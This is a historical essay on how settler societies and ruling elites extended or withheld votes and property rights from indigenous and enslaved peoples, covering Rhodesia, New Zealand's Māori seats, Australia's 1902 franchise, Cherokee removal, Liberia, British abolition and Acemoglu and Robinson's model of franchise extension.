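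The pretence weakened as more Africans qualified to vote. The 1961 constitution created a second voters' roll with lower requirements, which in practice elected 15 of the 65 members of parliament. Ian Smith's Rhodesian government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid African rule, and in 1969 it adopted openly racial rolls. Whites got 50 seats and Africans 16. The number of African seats could rise only as Africans paid a larger share of the country's income tax, and could never exceed half the total.

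By then some Africans had turned to guerrilla war. The war became much harder for the government to win after Portugal left neighbouring Mozambique in 1975 and South Africa, the government's main ally, began pressing it to settle. In January 1979, 85 per cent of those who voted in a whites-only referendum accepted a constitution that would bring in a black-led government but reserve 28 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites. The guerrillas fought on. That December, an agreement brokered by Britain cut the reserved seats to 20, to be kept for at least seven years, and for ten years barred the government from forcing landowners to sell without full compensation. Robert Mugabe won the election of 1980. His government abolished the white seats in 1987, and from 2000 it seized most of the country's white-owned farms, usually without paying for the land.

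## Settler democracies: Australia, New Zealand and the American frontier

White South Africans took most of the country's land but also needed African workers, so their governments tried more to control Africans than to remove them. Settlers in Australia and much of North America did most of their own farming or brought in workers from elsewhere. They mainly wanted land, and the people who lived on it were an obstacle to getting it. Mann (2000) argues in *Democracy and Ethnic War* that where indigenous people were of little use as forced labour, settlers tried to remove them by whatever means worked.

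Some settlers did use indigenous labour. Aboriginal stockmen worked on Queensland's cattle stations, often without wages, and from 1850 California let whites force Indian vagrants and children to work for them. But few employers relied on such labour as heavily as the South African mines. Black South Africans eventually gained political influence by withholding their work, which was not possible for people whose work hardly anyone needed.

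### The Treaty of Waitangi and the Māori vote

In 1840 about 540 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Under the English text, they gave up sovereignty, gained the rights of British subjects, and kept their lands but could sell them only to the Crown. Nearly all of them signed a Māori text instead, which used a word closer to "governorship" for what they were giving up and guaranteed their authority as chiefs.

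British subjects had no automatic right to vote. Under New Zealand's 1852 constitution a man generally needed property worth £50, and most Māori land belonged to communities. In 1853 the colony had about 56,400 Māori and 31,272 Europeans, but only about 300 of its 5,849 registered voters were Māori (Moon 2013, *‘A Proud Thing To Have Recorded’*). In 1859 the British government's lawyers advised that Māori could not vote without individual title to land.

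War broke out in the North Island in 1860. The government's opponents included supporters of the King Movement, which had chosen a Māori king partly to stop land sales. Other tribes fought for the Crown or stayed neutral. The government confiscated more than a million hectares, some of it from people who had not rebelled.

In October 1867, while fighting continued, New Zealand's Parliament passed the Maori Representation Act. It created four districts, each of which would elect one Māori member, and gave the vote in them to Māori men aged 21 and over (New Zealand Legislation, *Maori Representation Act 1867*). These men did not have to own property, whereas Pākehā (European) men faced a property test until 1879. The Act was due to expire after five years because its supporters expected Māori to acquire individual land titles and vote like everyone else.

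Donald McLean, who introduced the bill, told Parliament that Māori paid £45,000 a year in tax and owned three-quarters of the North Island. James Fitzgerald, a former Native Minister, had earlier written that "To expect men to respect law who don't enjoy it is absurd". A quarrel between northern and southern settlers also shaped the Act. Gold rushes had drawn people to the South Island, which gained seats in Parliament. According to *Parliament established*, in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia Te Ara, northern politicians proposed the four seats to restore the balance, with three in the north and all four held by Pākehā. Southern politicians insisted on Māori members, and as part of the bargain demanded Māori reserves in Dunedin for their own provincial government.

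An educational blog post, NWO's *Why are there separate parliamentary seats for Māori?* (2020), gives a more hostile explanation. It says settlers feared that Māori with individual land titles would soon outvote them in some northern districts, and wanted to confine Māori voters to a few seats. Some politicians may have intended this, but the Act did not confine all Māori voters to those seats. Te Ara's *Miners' rights* notes that several thousand Māori freeholders already on the ordinary rolls could vote in both systems until 1893.

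### What four seats were worth

Māori had four seats, but by population they should have had about 15 beside the 72 that Pākehā held, according to Te Ara. Moon puts the figure at over twenty. On either estimate, a Māori vote counted for about a quarter of a Pākehā vote or less. The four Māori members could not stop a bill, and officials in the Native Department regarded the seats as a gesture of goodwill and did not expect them to affect legislation.

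Many Māori were unimpressed as well. Magistrates who explained the new system in 1868 reported "great apathy", partly because people did not see how a man from one tribe could represent another. The first members came from tribes that had fought for the Crown or stayed neutral (New Zealand Law Society, *Māori Representation Act introduced 150 years ago*). Some struggled to follow debates in English. Māori voters did not get a secret ballot until 1937.

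Parliament renewed the Māori seats in 1872 and made them permanent in 1876, but they did little to protect Māori land. The share of the North Island that Māori held fell from about three-quarters in 1867 to about 40 per cent by 1890, largely because a new court converted communal land into individual titles, which were easier to buy. In 1877 the chief justice called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity" as a transfer of sovereignty.

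The Māori seats became more valuable when the parties were evenly matched. After the 1946 election Labour had a majority of four, and it held all four Māori seats. The number stayed at four for more than a century. In 1976 a newly elected government fixed it there regardless of how many Māori chose to enrol in Māori districts, as NZHistory's *A victim of neglect?* explains. Ten years later a royal commission concluded that separate seats had not helped Māori and recommended proportional representation instead. New Zealand adopted proportional representation in the 1990s but kept the Māori seats, which have since increased to seven.

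### The Australian Franchise Act of 1902

The six Australian colonies formed a federation in 1901, and the new parliament had to decide who could vote. *From Secret Ballot to Democracy Sausage* (Brett, 2019) describes the debate over the government's bill, which gave the vote to every adult who had "resided" in the country for six months, including women and Aboriginal people. Labor members objected to the word "resided" because magistrates had used it to keep men who lived in tents off the rolls. Parliament changed it to "lived" so that white bullock drivers who slept under their carts would not lose their votes.

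The same parliament was much less careful about Aboriginal people. Four of the six states allowed them to vote, though New South Wales and Victoria excluded anyone on charitable aid, including those living on missions. At the Point McLeay mission in South Australia, 81 people had voted in 1896. Alexander Matheson, a senator from Western Australia, moved to exclude from voting any "aboriginal native" of Australia, Asia, Africa and the Pacific islands. Richard O'Connor, who was steering the bill through the Senate, supported keeping Asians out of the country but called Matheson's proposal for Aboriginal people "a monstrous and a savage application" of the White Australia policy. He said their people had owned the land for centuries.

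O'Connor won in the Senate, but the House of Representatives restored the exclusion by 27 votes to 5, and the government accepted it to save the rest of the bill. In the official text on the Federal Register of Legislation (1902), the marginal note beside the clause is "Disqualification of coloured races". The same clause exempts the natives of New Zealand, so a Māori man or woman living in Sydney could vote in federal elections, while most Aboriginal people could not.

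Several members expressed disgust at the idea of Aboriginal women voting. Others worried about who would benefit from Aboriginal votes. Chris Watson, the Labor leader, said he had no objection in principle to an Aboriginal man voting on his own initiative. But he feared that in the north and west the squatters, who held the large grazing properties, would control the votes of workers who were "practically slaves". His party helped to take away these workers' vote instead of protecting them from their employers.

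Australia's constitution left Aboriginal people out of the population count so that Queensland and Western Australia would not get extra seats for people who did not vote. The American constitution had given slave states extra seats by counting three-fifths of their slaves.

### From 1902 to the referendum of 1967

Section 41 of Australia's constitution protected the federal vote of people who could vote in their own state. Officials decided that it covered only those on a state roll in 1902, so the number of Aboriginal voters could only shrink. In 1933 electoral officers unlawfully struck eleven people at Point McLeay off the roll, although they had been voting since 1902, and nobody challenged the removals.

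An Indian immigrant in Victoria, Mitta Bullosh, did challenge the officials in 1924, and a magistrate ruled for him. The Australian government appealed, then dropped the case under pressure from the British government, which was worried about opinion in India. Parliament gave the vote to the 2,300 Indians in Australia, which avoided a precedent that might have helped Aboriginal people. Both groups had little power in Australia, but the British government wanted to avoid offending Indians.

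Aboriginal servicemen received the federal vote during the Second World War, and in 1949 Parliament extended it to all Aboriginal people who could vote in their own state. In 1961 a parliamentary committee found that about 30,000 people in Queensland and Western Australia were still excluded. The committee rejected proposals for a literacy or financial test, since white voters did not face one. In 1962 Parliament gave every Aboriginal adult the right to enrol. Enrolment became compulsory for them, as it already was for other Australians, in 1983.

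Australia's referendum of 27 May 1967 removed the constitutional clause that left Aboriginal people out of the population count, and it let the federal parliament make special laws for them in the states. Many people wrongly believe it also gave them the vote. Almost 91 per cent voted Yes, after a decade of campaigning by Aboriginal activists and their supporters. Aboriginal people were only about one per cent of the population, so the majority had little reason to fear their votes. Yes voters gave up very little power, and the result did not return any land.

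### Why New Zealand and Australia differed

Military strength was probably the main reason Māori gained seats in Parliament. At the height of the war the Crown needed about 18,000 troops against a few thousand Māori fighters, and the British government wanted its soldiers back. Aboriginal people also resisted, and in the 1890s a Bunuba man named Jandamarra led a three-year guerrilla campaign in Western Australia. But Aboriginal fighters worked in small groups, and by 1902 settlers had little to fear from them outside the remote north. Military strength was not enough on its own, however. The Lakota and their allies destroyed an American cavalry force in 1876 but got no seats in Congress.

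The Treaty of Waitangi gave Māori and their supporters a promise to appeal to, while Aboriginal people had no treaty. But Māori men did not get the vote without a property test until 27 years after the Treaty took effect. The United States made hundreds of treaties with Indian nations. In an 1835 treaty, it promised the Cherokees a delegate in the House of Representatives, but Congress had not seated one by the end of the twentieth century.

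Māori also shared a language, and the King Movement gave some of them a common leader, while Aboriginal people spoke hundreds of languages and had no body that could bargain for the whole continent. But Māori were far from united, and their divisions may have helped them get the seats in Parliament, because the government had Māori allies to reward and hoped to draw others away from the King.

Settler politicians in both countries calculated who would gain. In New Zealand the Māori seats suited northern settlers, while in Australia Labor thought Aboriginal votes would go to its opponents. Racial theory explains less than these calculations do, because politicians in both countries believed that the indigenous population was dying out. Even O'Connor, the strongest defender of the Aboriginal vote, called Aboriginal people "a failing race". Australians ranked Māori higher, but the reasons Brett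 lists are villages, settled farming and the capacity to organise for war, so part of the supposed racial difference was a judgement about strength. Australian politicians may also have remembered that New Zealand could still join the federation.

Comparing two countries that differed in so many ways cannot settle why settlers included Māori in the political system. Most likely, Māori were strong enough, and useful enough as allies, for settlers to want them inside it, and settlers then kept the number of Māori seats too low to threaten their own control.

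### Indian land in the Supreme Court

American settlers also had a law of property, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether Indians were owners under it. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), one side claimed land in Illinois that speculators had bought directly from Indian nations in the 1770s, while William M'Intosh had bought his from the federal government. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh, reasoning that under the principle of discovery, European nations had acquired the ultimate title to American land and the United States had inherited it. Indians could live on the land but sell it only to the government. Marshall did not claim that this was just, but wrote that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny".

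Eric Kades, a legal historian, argues that Indians received less for their land because the government's monopoly on buying it kept settlers from bidding against one another. The Treaty of Waitangi gave the Crown the same monopoly, and New Zealand's Supreme Court cited Marshall when it upheld the monopoly in 1847. The next year an agent of the Crown bought a large part of the South Island for £2,000.

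The Cherokees, who lived mostly in Georgia and the neighbouring states, had adopted much of what whites called civilisation. They farmed, ran a newspaper in their own language, and adopted a written constitution in 1827. Some owned black slaves, and the constitution denied the vote to people of African descent. Georgia wanted their land, especially after prospectors found gold there. It extended its laws to Cherokee territory and stopped Indians from testifying against whites in court. In 1830 Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to move eastern Indians beyond the Mississippi. The House passed the bill by 102 votes to 97, despite petitions from thousands of northerners. The historian Daniel Walker Howe points out that it would have failed without the extra seats that southern states received for their slaves.

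The Cherokees sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court held that they were not a foreign nation and could not bring the case. Samuel Worcester, a white missionary from Vermont, was able to bring his own case after Georgia sentenced him to four years' hard labour for refusing to swear the oath it demanded of whites living among the Cherokees. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) Marshall ruled that the Cherokee nation was a distinct community in which Georgia's laws "can have no force". Georgia kept Worcester in prison until the following year. Jackson did nothing to help him, and wrote to a friend that the decision had "fell still born".

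### The land lotteries

By then Georgia was already giving the land away by lottery. It had distributed Creek land this way since 1805, and in 1832 it did the same with Cherokee land, in lots of 160 acres, or 40 acres where it expected gold. Rich and poor white men had the same chance of winning. Married men could draw twice, and widows and orphans could take part. The economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that nearly every adult white man in the state took part, and that a winning ticket was worth about as much as the median family's wealth. The state excluded anyone who had dug for gold on Cherokee land without permission.

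Many Cherokees were still on the land. John Ross, their principal chief, came home from Washington in 1835 to find a lottery winner living in his house. That December a minority of Cherokees signed a treaty giving up the whole territory, and the Senate ratified it by one vote. In 1838 soldiers forced out most of those who remained. About 16,000 people were moving west or preparing to, and historians often estimate that 4,000 died.

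Evidence from Georgia suggests that a government can take outsiders' property without making its own citizens uneasy. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) the Supreme Court protected white buyers of land that Georgia had sold while Indians still occupied it, even though bribed legislators had approved the sale. The historian Stuart Banner argues that American lawyers came to see Indians as mere occupants partly because states had been granting land before buying it from them. On this account, weaker Indian rights made settlers' titles safer. The historian Claudio Saunt shows that New York financiers invested heavily in land taken from southern Indians in the 1830s, which they would hardly have done if the seizures had frightened them.

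Some whites did lose when their own interests were tied to the rights of the excluded. The speculators in *Johnson* lost land because they had bought it from Indians, and Worcester lost his freedom because he lived among the Cherokees. The legal scholar K-Sue Park also argues that colonists, in their dealings with Indians, first made it easy to seize land for unpaid debts, and later applied the practice to one another. This made white debtors less secure, but it had little to do with the lotteries.

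### Mann's thesis

Mann (2005) thinks settlers' democracy and their violence were connected by more than coincidence. In *The Dark Side of Democracy*, he claims that "The more settlers controlled colonial institutions, the more murderous the cleansing", and calls this the most direct link he has found between democracy and mass murder. But he thinks stable democracies that protect minorities are less likely to commit such violence than authoritarian states, and that a government stops being democratic while it is carrying out the violence.

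Mann explains this by how settlers defined "the people". An emperor ruled over many ranks and peoples, who did not need to have anything in common. Settlers claimed to govern in the name of the people, and they defined the people as European because including the indigenous population would have meant sharing power and land with it. Imperial governments, and often churches, were milder. Britain tried in 1763 to stop colonists settling west of the Appalachians, and he notes that most Indians sided with the Crown in the American Revolution.

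Mann's main example is California. He estimates that it had 310,000 Indians in 1769, when the Spanish missions began, and half as many in 1848. Two years later California became a state in which all white men could vote. The legislature raised $1.1 million for militias to fight Indians, and the governor predicted a war that would continue until the Indians were extinct. By 1860 only 31,000 were left, a fall of 80 per cent in twelve years. Bull (2006), reviewing Mann's book, repeats his comparison with Nazi rule, which also lasted twelve years and killed about 70 per cent of the Jews under it.

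The comparison suggests more deliberate killing than Mann's own figures support. He attributes about 60 per cent of the Californian deaths to disease, 30 per cent to hunger and 10 per cent to direct killing, though the share killed was higher after 1850. The historian Benjamin Madley has counted at least 9,000 Californian Indians killed by non-Indians between 1846 and 1873, a small part of the total loss. Settlers caused much of the hunger and did little about the disease, so they were responsible for many more deaths than the direct killings, but the Nazis set out to kill nearly all their victims.

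In Australia, Mann argues, settlers took almost all the fertile land and had little use for Aboriginal labour. Bull puts the Aboriginal population loss at 80 per cent. Some of the history fits the thesis well. In 1838 the British governor of New South Wales had seven white men hanged for a massacre of Aboriginal people at Myall Creek, despite loud protests from settlers. Queensland's settlers gained self-government in 1859, and the Native Police, Aboriginal troopers under white officers, killed many thousands of people on its frontier. But Tasmania had no elected parliament when war and disease destroyed most of its Aboriginal population in the 1820s and 1830s. An appointed governor declared martial law and sent over 2,000 men across the island to drive Aboriginal people from their land.

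### Mann's critics

The sociologist Dylan Riley thinks the settler colonies are among the few cases that support Mann's wider theory, since authoritarian governments carried out the Armenian, Jewish and Rwandan genocides. But in *Democracy's Graveyards* he also points out that the Tsar's armies deported the Circassians and Chechens from the Caucasus in the 1860s. Russia was an autocracy, so a government could clear land of its inhabitants without voters demanding it.

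Riley also explains why Spanish rule in Mexico was brutal without being genocidal. The conquerors found a large, organised society and needed local allies to control its wealth. That need could explain the difference between Mexico and California even if settlers' votes had no effect. The population figures cannot show which explanation is right. Mann reports losses of around 95 per cent in most colonised regions of the Americas, including those that Spain ruled, and disease caused much of the loss everywhere.

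In his 2006 review of Mann's *The Dark Side of Democracy* for *Sociology*, Shaw objects that Mann treats war as an outside event when it was usually how the killing happened. Settlers were armed almost everywhere and often at war with the people whose land they wanted. Shaw quotes Mann's remark that the temptation to violence grows when there is "little fear of retaliation". He also dislikes the word "cleansing", which he considers a perpetrators' euphemism.

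Mann's sources are another weakness. For the American cases he relied heavily on David Stannard, whose population estimates are at the high end, and on Ward Churchill. A university committee later found that Churchill had committed research misconduct, including in his claims about smallpox among Indians.

New Zealand is also a difficult case for the thesis. Its settlers governed themselves from the 1850s and wanted land as badly as the Australians did. They fought Māori and confiscated their land, but they did not try to exterminate Māori and gave them seats in Parliament. Self-government removed an imperial restraint on settlers. This was probably most dangerous where they wanted the land, had little use for the people on it and did not fear them, because nothing else restrained them there.

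### Liberia

Black American settlers also drew such a line. From the early 1820s the American Colonization Society, a private organisation with both antislavery and slaveholding members, sent free black Americans and newly freed slaves to the coast of West Africa. The settlers declared independence as Liberia in 1847, complaining in their declaration that the law in parts of the United States had shut them out of "all the rights and privileges of men". Their constitution banned slavery, stated that all men are born equally free, and allowed only people of colour to become citizens.

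The settlers and their descendants, the Americo-Liberians, were never more than a few per cent of Liberia's population. They spoke English, were mostly Christian, and regarded the indigenous peoples as uncivilised. The division was cultural, and some outsiders were able to cross it. Thousands of Africans whom the American navy had freed from slave ships also settled in Liberia and gradually joined the ruling group. In 1904 the government recognised indigenous people as citizens, but it still did not let them vote, and it taxed their huts and made them build roads.

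Liberia's settlers wanted labour as well as land. In 1930 an international commission, set up after the League of Nations took up the matter, reported that senior officials had used soldiers to round up indigenous men and ship them to plantations on the Spanish island of Fernando Po, by methods it found hard to distinguish from slave raiding. The president and vice-president resigned, but their party stayed in power.

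In 1946 President William Tubman gave the vote to indigenous Liberians who owned property or paid the hut tax. Indigenous Liberians had not forced him to, though he gained supporters in the interior whom he could use against rivals in the old families. Americo-Liberians kept control of the government until 1980, when indigenous soldiers killed Tubman's successor and shot thirteen of his officials on a beach in the capital.

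## British abolition and other cases of rights extended to outsiders

Liberia's president gained supporters when he gave the vote to indigenous Liberians. British voters had no such reason to care about the slaves in the Caribbean colonies, who lived thousands of miles away and would never vote in a parliamentary election. Yet Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. For decades afterwards, the Royal Navy tried to stop other countries' slave ships. Few, if any, other electorates have given up as much for people with so little power over them.

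### Petitions, sugar and testimony

In 1772 an English court ruled that a master could not force a slave in England to leave the country, and many people took this to mean that English law did not recognise slavery. Most Britons already thought slavery was wrong, but few did anything about it until the 1780s. In 1787 campaigners, most of them Quakers, founded a committee in London to abolish the slave trade, expecting that this would eventually end slavery too. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence for them, and William Wilberforce led the cause in the House of Commons.

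Few Britons could vote, so the abolition committee relied on petitions. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape count 102 petitions in 1788. In 1791–92 there were 519, with about 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who had elected the Parliament that received them.

Campaigners also asked people to stop buying sugar. William Fox calculated in a 1791 pamphlet that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for 21 months. Clarkson thought that about 300,000 people joined the boycott, though he was not a neutral source. In the 1820s Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, promoted another boycott and demanded immediate emancipation while the male leaders still favoured gradual emancipation. The boycotts probably cost the planters little,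 but they gave women, who could not vote, a way to take part.

Former slaves told the public what slavery was like. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his freedom in 1766, published his autobiography in 1789 and toured Britain to sell it. Some scholars doubt his account of an African childhood, because two early records give his birthplace as South Carolina. Mary Prince, who had left her owners in London, described floggings in Bermuda and Antigua in a book published in 1831. She was free in England but would have been a slave again if she had returned to her husband in Antigua.

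The Commons voted to abolish the slave trade in 1792, but the Lords delayed the measure, and then the war with revolutionary France made reform look dangerous. Parliament did not ban the trade until 1807. Planters treated their slaves no better afterwards, so in 1823 the campaigners turned against slavery itself. By 1831 they had some 1,300 local societies. Before the election of 1832 a journal published a list of candidates who had pledged to vote for emancipation, and between 140 and 200 of them won. In 1833 Parliament received over 5,000 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters.

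### Why the campaigners cared

Most of the abolition campaign's money and energy came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. They believed that Africans were children of God with the power of reason, and that slavery kept them from salvation. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that this belief alone would have led the Dissenters to make large sacrifices. They think the stronger motive was a fear that God would punish England for its sins. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen told his readers that they would find the reasons for God's anger in Africa and the West Indies.

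Dissenters also had their own grievances. The law barred them from universities and many public offices, and the Church of England, which enforced this, owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Planters in the colonies harassed Dissenting missionaries. An attack on slavery was therefore partly an attack on the people who oppressed Dissenters at home.

These motives don't fit neatly into either fear of retaliation or concern for the victim. The slaves could not punish England, but many Dissenters believed God would do so on their behalf. Others probably cared about the slaves themselves. But the campaigners respected Africans' souls more than their opinions, and hoped to turn them into pious Christians and obedient workers.

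The committed abolitionists never had a majority, and Wilberforce could usually count on only about thirty members of the Commons. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the abolitionists' success to a "saintly logroll", in which politicians with other goals adopt a moral cause to become more popular or respectable. In 1807 some conservatives preferred banning the slave trade to reforming Parliament, because the ban left their power at home intact. After the Great Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate and often decided which party governed.

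### The terms of emancipation

The owners got far better terms than the slaves. Parliament granted the owners £20 million, roughly 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, which was expected to raise taxes by 4 per cent for ten years. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could rightfully own a person, so there was nothing to compensate. Working-class radicals objected to their taxes going to rich planters. The grant passed anyway, largely because members of Parliament did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment.

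The freed people received no money. The law made those over six "apprentices", who had to work for their former owners without wages for up to 45 hours a week. Field workers were to serve for six years and others for four. Many members of Parliament thought the slaves were unready for freedom, but the scheme also gave owners several more years of unpaid labour on top of the grant.

Apprentices resisted the work, and owners treated them much as before. Abolitionists organised more meetings and petitions, arguing that the country had paid £20 million and slavery had continued. In March 1838 the Commons rejected a motion to end apprenticeship at once, but the motion won 215 of 484 votes even though the leaders of both parties opposed it. Apprenticeship ended that August.

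Freedom did not bring political equality. Property qualifications kept most black Jamaicans from voting. In 1865, after the authorities killed more than 400 people while suppressing a rebellion at Morant Bay, the island's assembly gave up its powers and left Jamaica under direct British rule.

### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They added up the yearly averages of several kinds of loss.

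| Loss | Share of national income (%) |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade and supplies for it | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

These figures add up to 1.95, but the printed total is 1.78, which is the sum without the exports to West Africa. That line may have been left out to avoid counting some goods twice, but the article does not explain the difference or how each loss was calculated.

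More than three-quarters of Kaufmann and Pape's total is lost trade, which is the hardest part to measure. A merchant who could no longer sell slaves could put his ships and money into another business, so Britain lost less than the value of the trade he gave up. Taxpayers paid the compensation, but about half of it went to owners living in Britain, so much of it stayed in the country. The government's costs, the lost customs revenue and the higher sugar prices come to 0.46 per cent of national income, twice the average of 0.23 per cent that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996. The policy would still be unusually expensive if its true cost were much lower than Kaufmann and Pape's estimate.

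About 5,000 British people, mostly sailors, also died, nearly all of them from disease. The patrols caused disputes with France and the United States, and in 1850 the navy attacked slave ships inside Brazilian harbours. For decades the effort achieved little, because slave traders sailed under other countries' flags. Ships carried an average of 525,000 slaves across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade ended after British pressure led Brazil and Cuba to stop importing slaves.

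The public's willingness to pay had limits. After emancipation, high duties on foreign sugar protected the colonies' free labour from competition with slave plantations and cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. In 1846 Parliament began to remove this protection. Britons bought more slave-grown sugar, and the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba rose. But in 1850 Parliament refused to withdraw the patrols against the slave trade. Research by Gwee and Tan, described in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The British War on Slavery* (2025), found that principled opposition to the trade was the main reason members voted for the patrols.

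### Williams and Drescher

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave a less flattering explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery had helped start Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that Britain abolished the slave trade partly because the West Indian colonies had become less profitable. In his view, British manufacturers no longer needed the colonies and no longer wanted to pay for their protection.

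Seymour Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, answered that Britain had abolished the slave trade when it was worth more than ever. He used trade statistics, as Williams had. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at about 21 per cent in the years around abolition. British ships were carrying about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar. The colonies declined later, partly because of abolition, and by 1850 their share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent.

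Most historians now side with Drescher on 1807, but Williams still has defenders. One argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Williams's critics contradict themselves, since some call slavery too unimportant to have started the Industrial Revolution and others call it so important that abolition was economic suicide. The two claims are compatible, because British West Indian sugar was worth about 4 per cent of national income in 1805–06, enough to make endangering it a serious matter but perhaps too little to explain industrialisation.

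Williams's argument is more plausible for 1833. By then the planters were poorer, and their firm supporters in the Commons had fallen from at least 35 in the mid-1820s to fewer than 20. Economic decline probably made the owners easier to defeat, though it may not explain why anyone wanted to free the slaves.

### The revolt in Jamaica

The slaves had some power too. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon in western Jamaica, planned a strike in which slaves would refuse to go back to work after Christmas 1831 unless their owners paid them. It turned into a revolt, and as many as 60,000 people may have joined, about a fifth of the island's slaves. The rebels burned plantations and killed about 14 white people. Soldiers and militia killed some 200 slaves, and courts had more than 300 executed, including Sharpe. White mobs blamed the missionaries for the revolt and destroyed Baptist and Methodist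 chapels.

Kaufmann and Pape treat the revolt mainly as something that discredited the planters. The attacks on their chapels horrified British Methodists and Baptists, and missionaries returned to Britain to campaign for emancipation. The slaves' resistance therefore mattered partly because of how British voters reacted to it.

It also made slavery look dangerous to keep. Members of Parliament remembered Haiti, where slaves had risen in 1791 and eventually defeated French, Spanish and British armies. In 1832 Thomas Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce as the abolitionists' leader, warned the Commons that if slavery continued there would be civil war in the colonies, and that the people of England would favour the slaves.

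Earlier revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 had not brought emancipation, so the danger of revolt was probably not enough by itself. The Jamaican revolt came just before an election in which abolitionists did unusually well, so the two causes are hard to separate. But concern for the excluded does not fully explain even this case.

### A model of why elites share power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argue that rich men in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to poorer men, who would probably tax them, because the poor threatened to revolt and the rich could not credibly promise to treat them better later. This theory does not require the rich to have cared about the poor.

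In the model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In most years the poor are too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally, perhaps after a war or a bad harvest, they can. The rich can then pay the poor to stay quiet, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger passes. If the danger is rare, the poor will get little from the payments and may prefer to revolt while they can. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem, because they can then set taxes themselves in every later year.

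Let *y* be a poor person's yearly income and *T* the largest yearly payment that the rich can make through taxes. Let *R* be the yearly income he would have after a successful revolt, which destroys some of the country's wealth. In any year there is a probability *q* that revolt is possible, and people value next year's income at a fraction β of this year's. The rich have to give up power when

y + T[1 − β(1 − q)] < R < y + T

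The left side is the value to a poor person of payments made only in dangerous years, averaged over time starting from a dangerous year. The right side is his yearly income under democracy, when he receives *T* every year. Extending the vote prevents a revolt if *R* lies between the two.

Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, the rich can pay him at most 4 more, and a revolt would give him 12. If β is 0.9 and revolt is possible once in twenty years on average, so that *q* is 0.05, his income with occasional payments is worth 10 + 4 × 0.145, or about 10.6 a year. That is less than 12, so he would revolt if the rich offered only payments. Democracy gives him 14, so he would accept the vote instead. But if revolt were possible in four years out of five, his income with payments would be worth about 13.3 a year, and the rich could prevent a revolt by paying him and stay in power.

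Oddly, this means a group that can threaten constantly may be less likely to get the vote than one that can threaten only now and then. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps to explain why Germany's rulers introduced social insurance but kept control of the government, even though the country had the strongest socialist party in Europe before 1914.

Acemoglu and Robinson corrected the formal statement of their result in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018), but the example with a rare threat should still hold. Even if the poor expected to get the vote at the next dangerous moment, taking one payment and waiting would be worth about 11.6 a year to them, less than the 12 they could get from revolting now.

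### Reforms that fit and reforms that do not

The model fits Germany and Sweden after the First World War quite well. German soldiers and workers revolted in 1918 as the army collapsed, and the old elite accepted parliamentary democracy. Swedish conservatives blocked full democracy in 1917, but they gave way in 1918 after the German revolution and large protests at home. South Africa's settlement also fits in part, since whites gave up their monopoly on power after a revolt, though the revolt was a long one.

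Britain is harder to classify. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", and Acemoglu and Robinson quote this as evidence for the role of unrest. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they misinterpret Grey. There is also evidence from elections, where voters who had seen the rural riots of 1830 at first hand were more likely to choose reformers. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that peaceful agitation and members' own electoral interests both affected how the Commons voted on the bill. Riots in towns had some effect, but riots in the countryside did not.

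The Act of 1832 also left most of the rioters without a vote. It raised the electorate to 813,000, mostly by adding middle-class men. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that extending the vote to only part of the poor would be useless in their model, because the new voters could not outvote the rich. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow gradual reforms.

The second Reform Act, in 1867, followed riots in London's Hyde Park and gave the vote to many urban workers. Some historians explain it by party rivalry instead, because the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli adopted a bolder reform than the one he had helped to defeat a year earlier. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that he mostly added voters in the towns, where his party was weak, and lost the next election. That is reasonable evidence against the party rivalry explanation, though politicians sometimes misjudge what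 will win them votes.

Votes for women fit the model poorly. British suffragettes bombed buildings and cut telegraph wires, but they could not have overthrown the government. Acemoglu and Robinson think women got the vote mainly because people's values changed, and that changing values could have this effect because women's votes did not threaten to redistribute much wealth from rich to poor.

Russia seems to contradict the theory. After serfdom ended in 1861, the government set up elected local assemblies but gave peasants less representation in districts where they had rebelled more. One of the researchers who found this suggests, in Broadstreet's *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy*, that officials saw rebellious peasants as a threat and wanted to keep them from organising.

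Others doubt that rulers usually make such calculations. Daniel Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines every transition to democracy between 1800 and 2015. He found some deliberate reforms, as when the king of Denmark accepted a constitution in 1848, but most transitions looked less planned.

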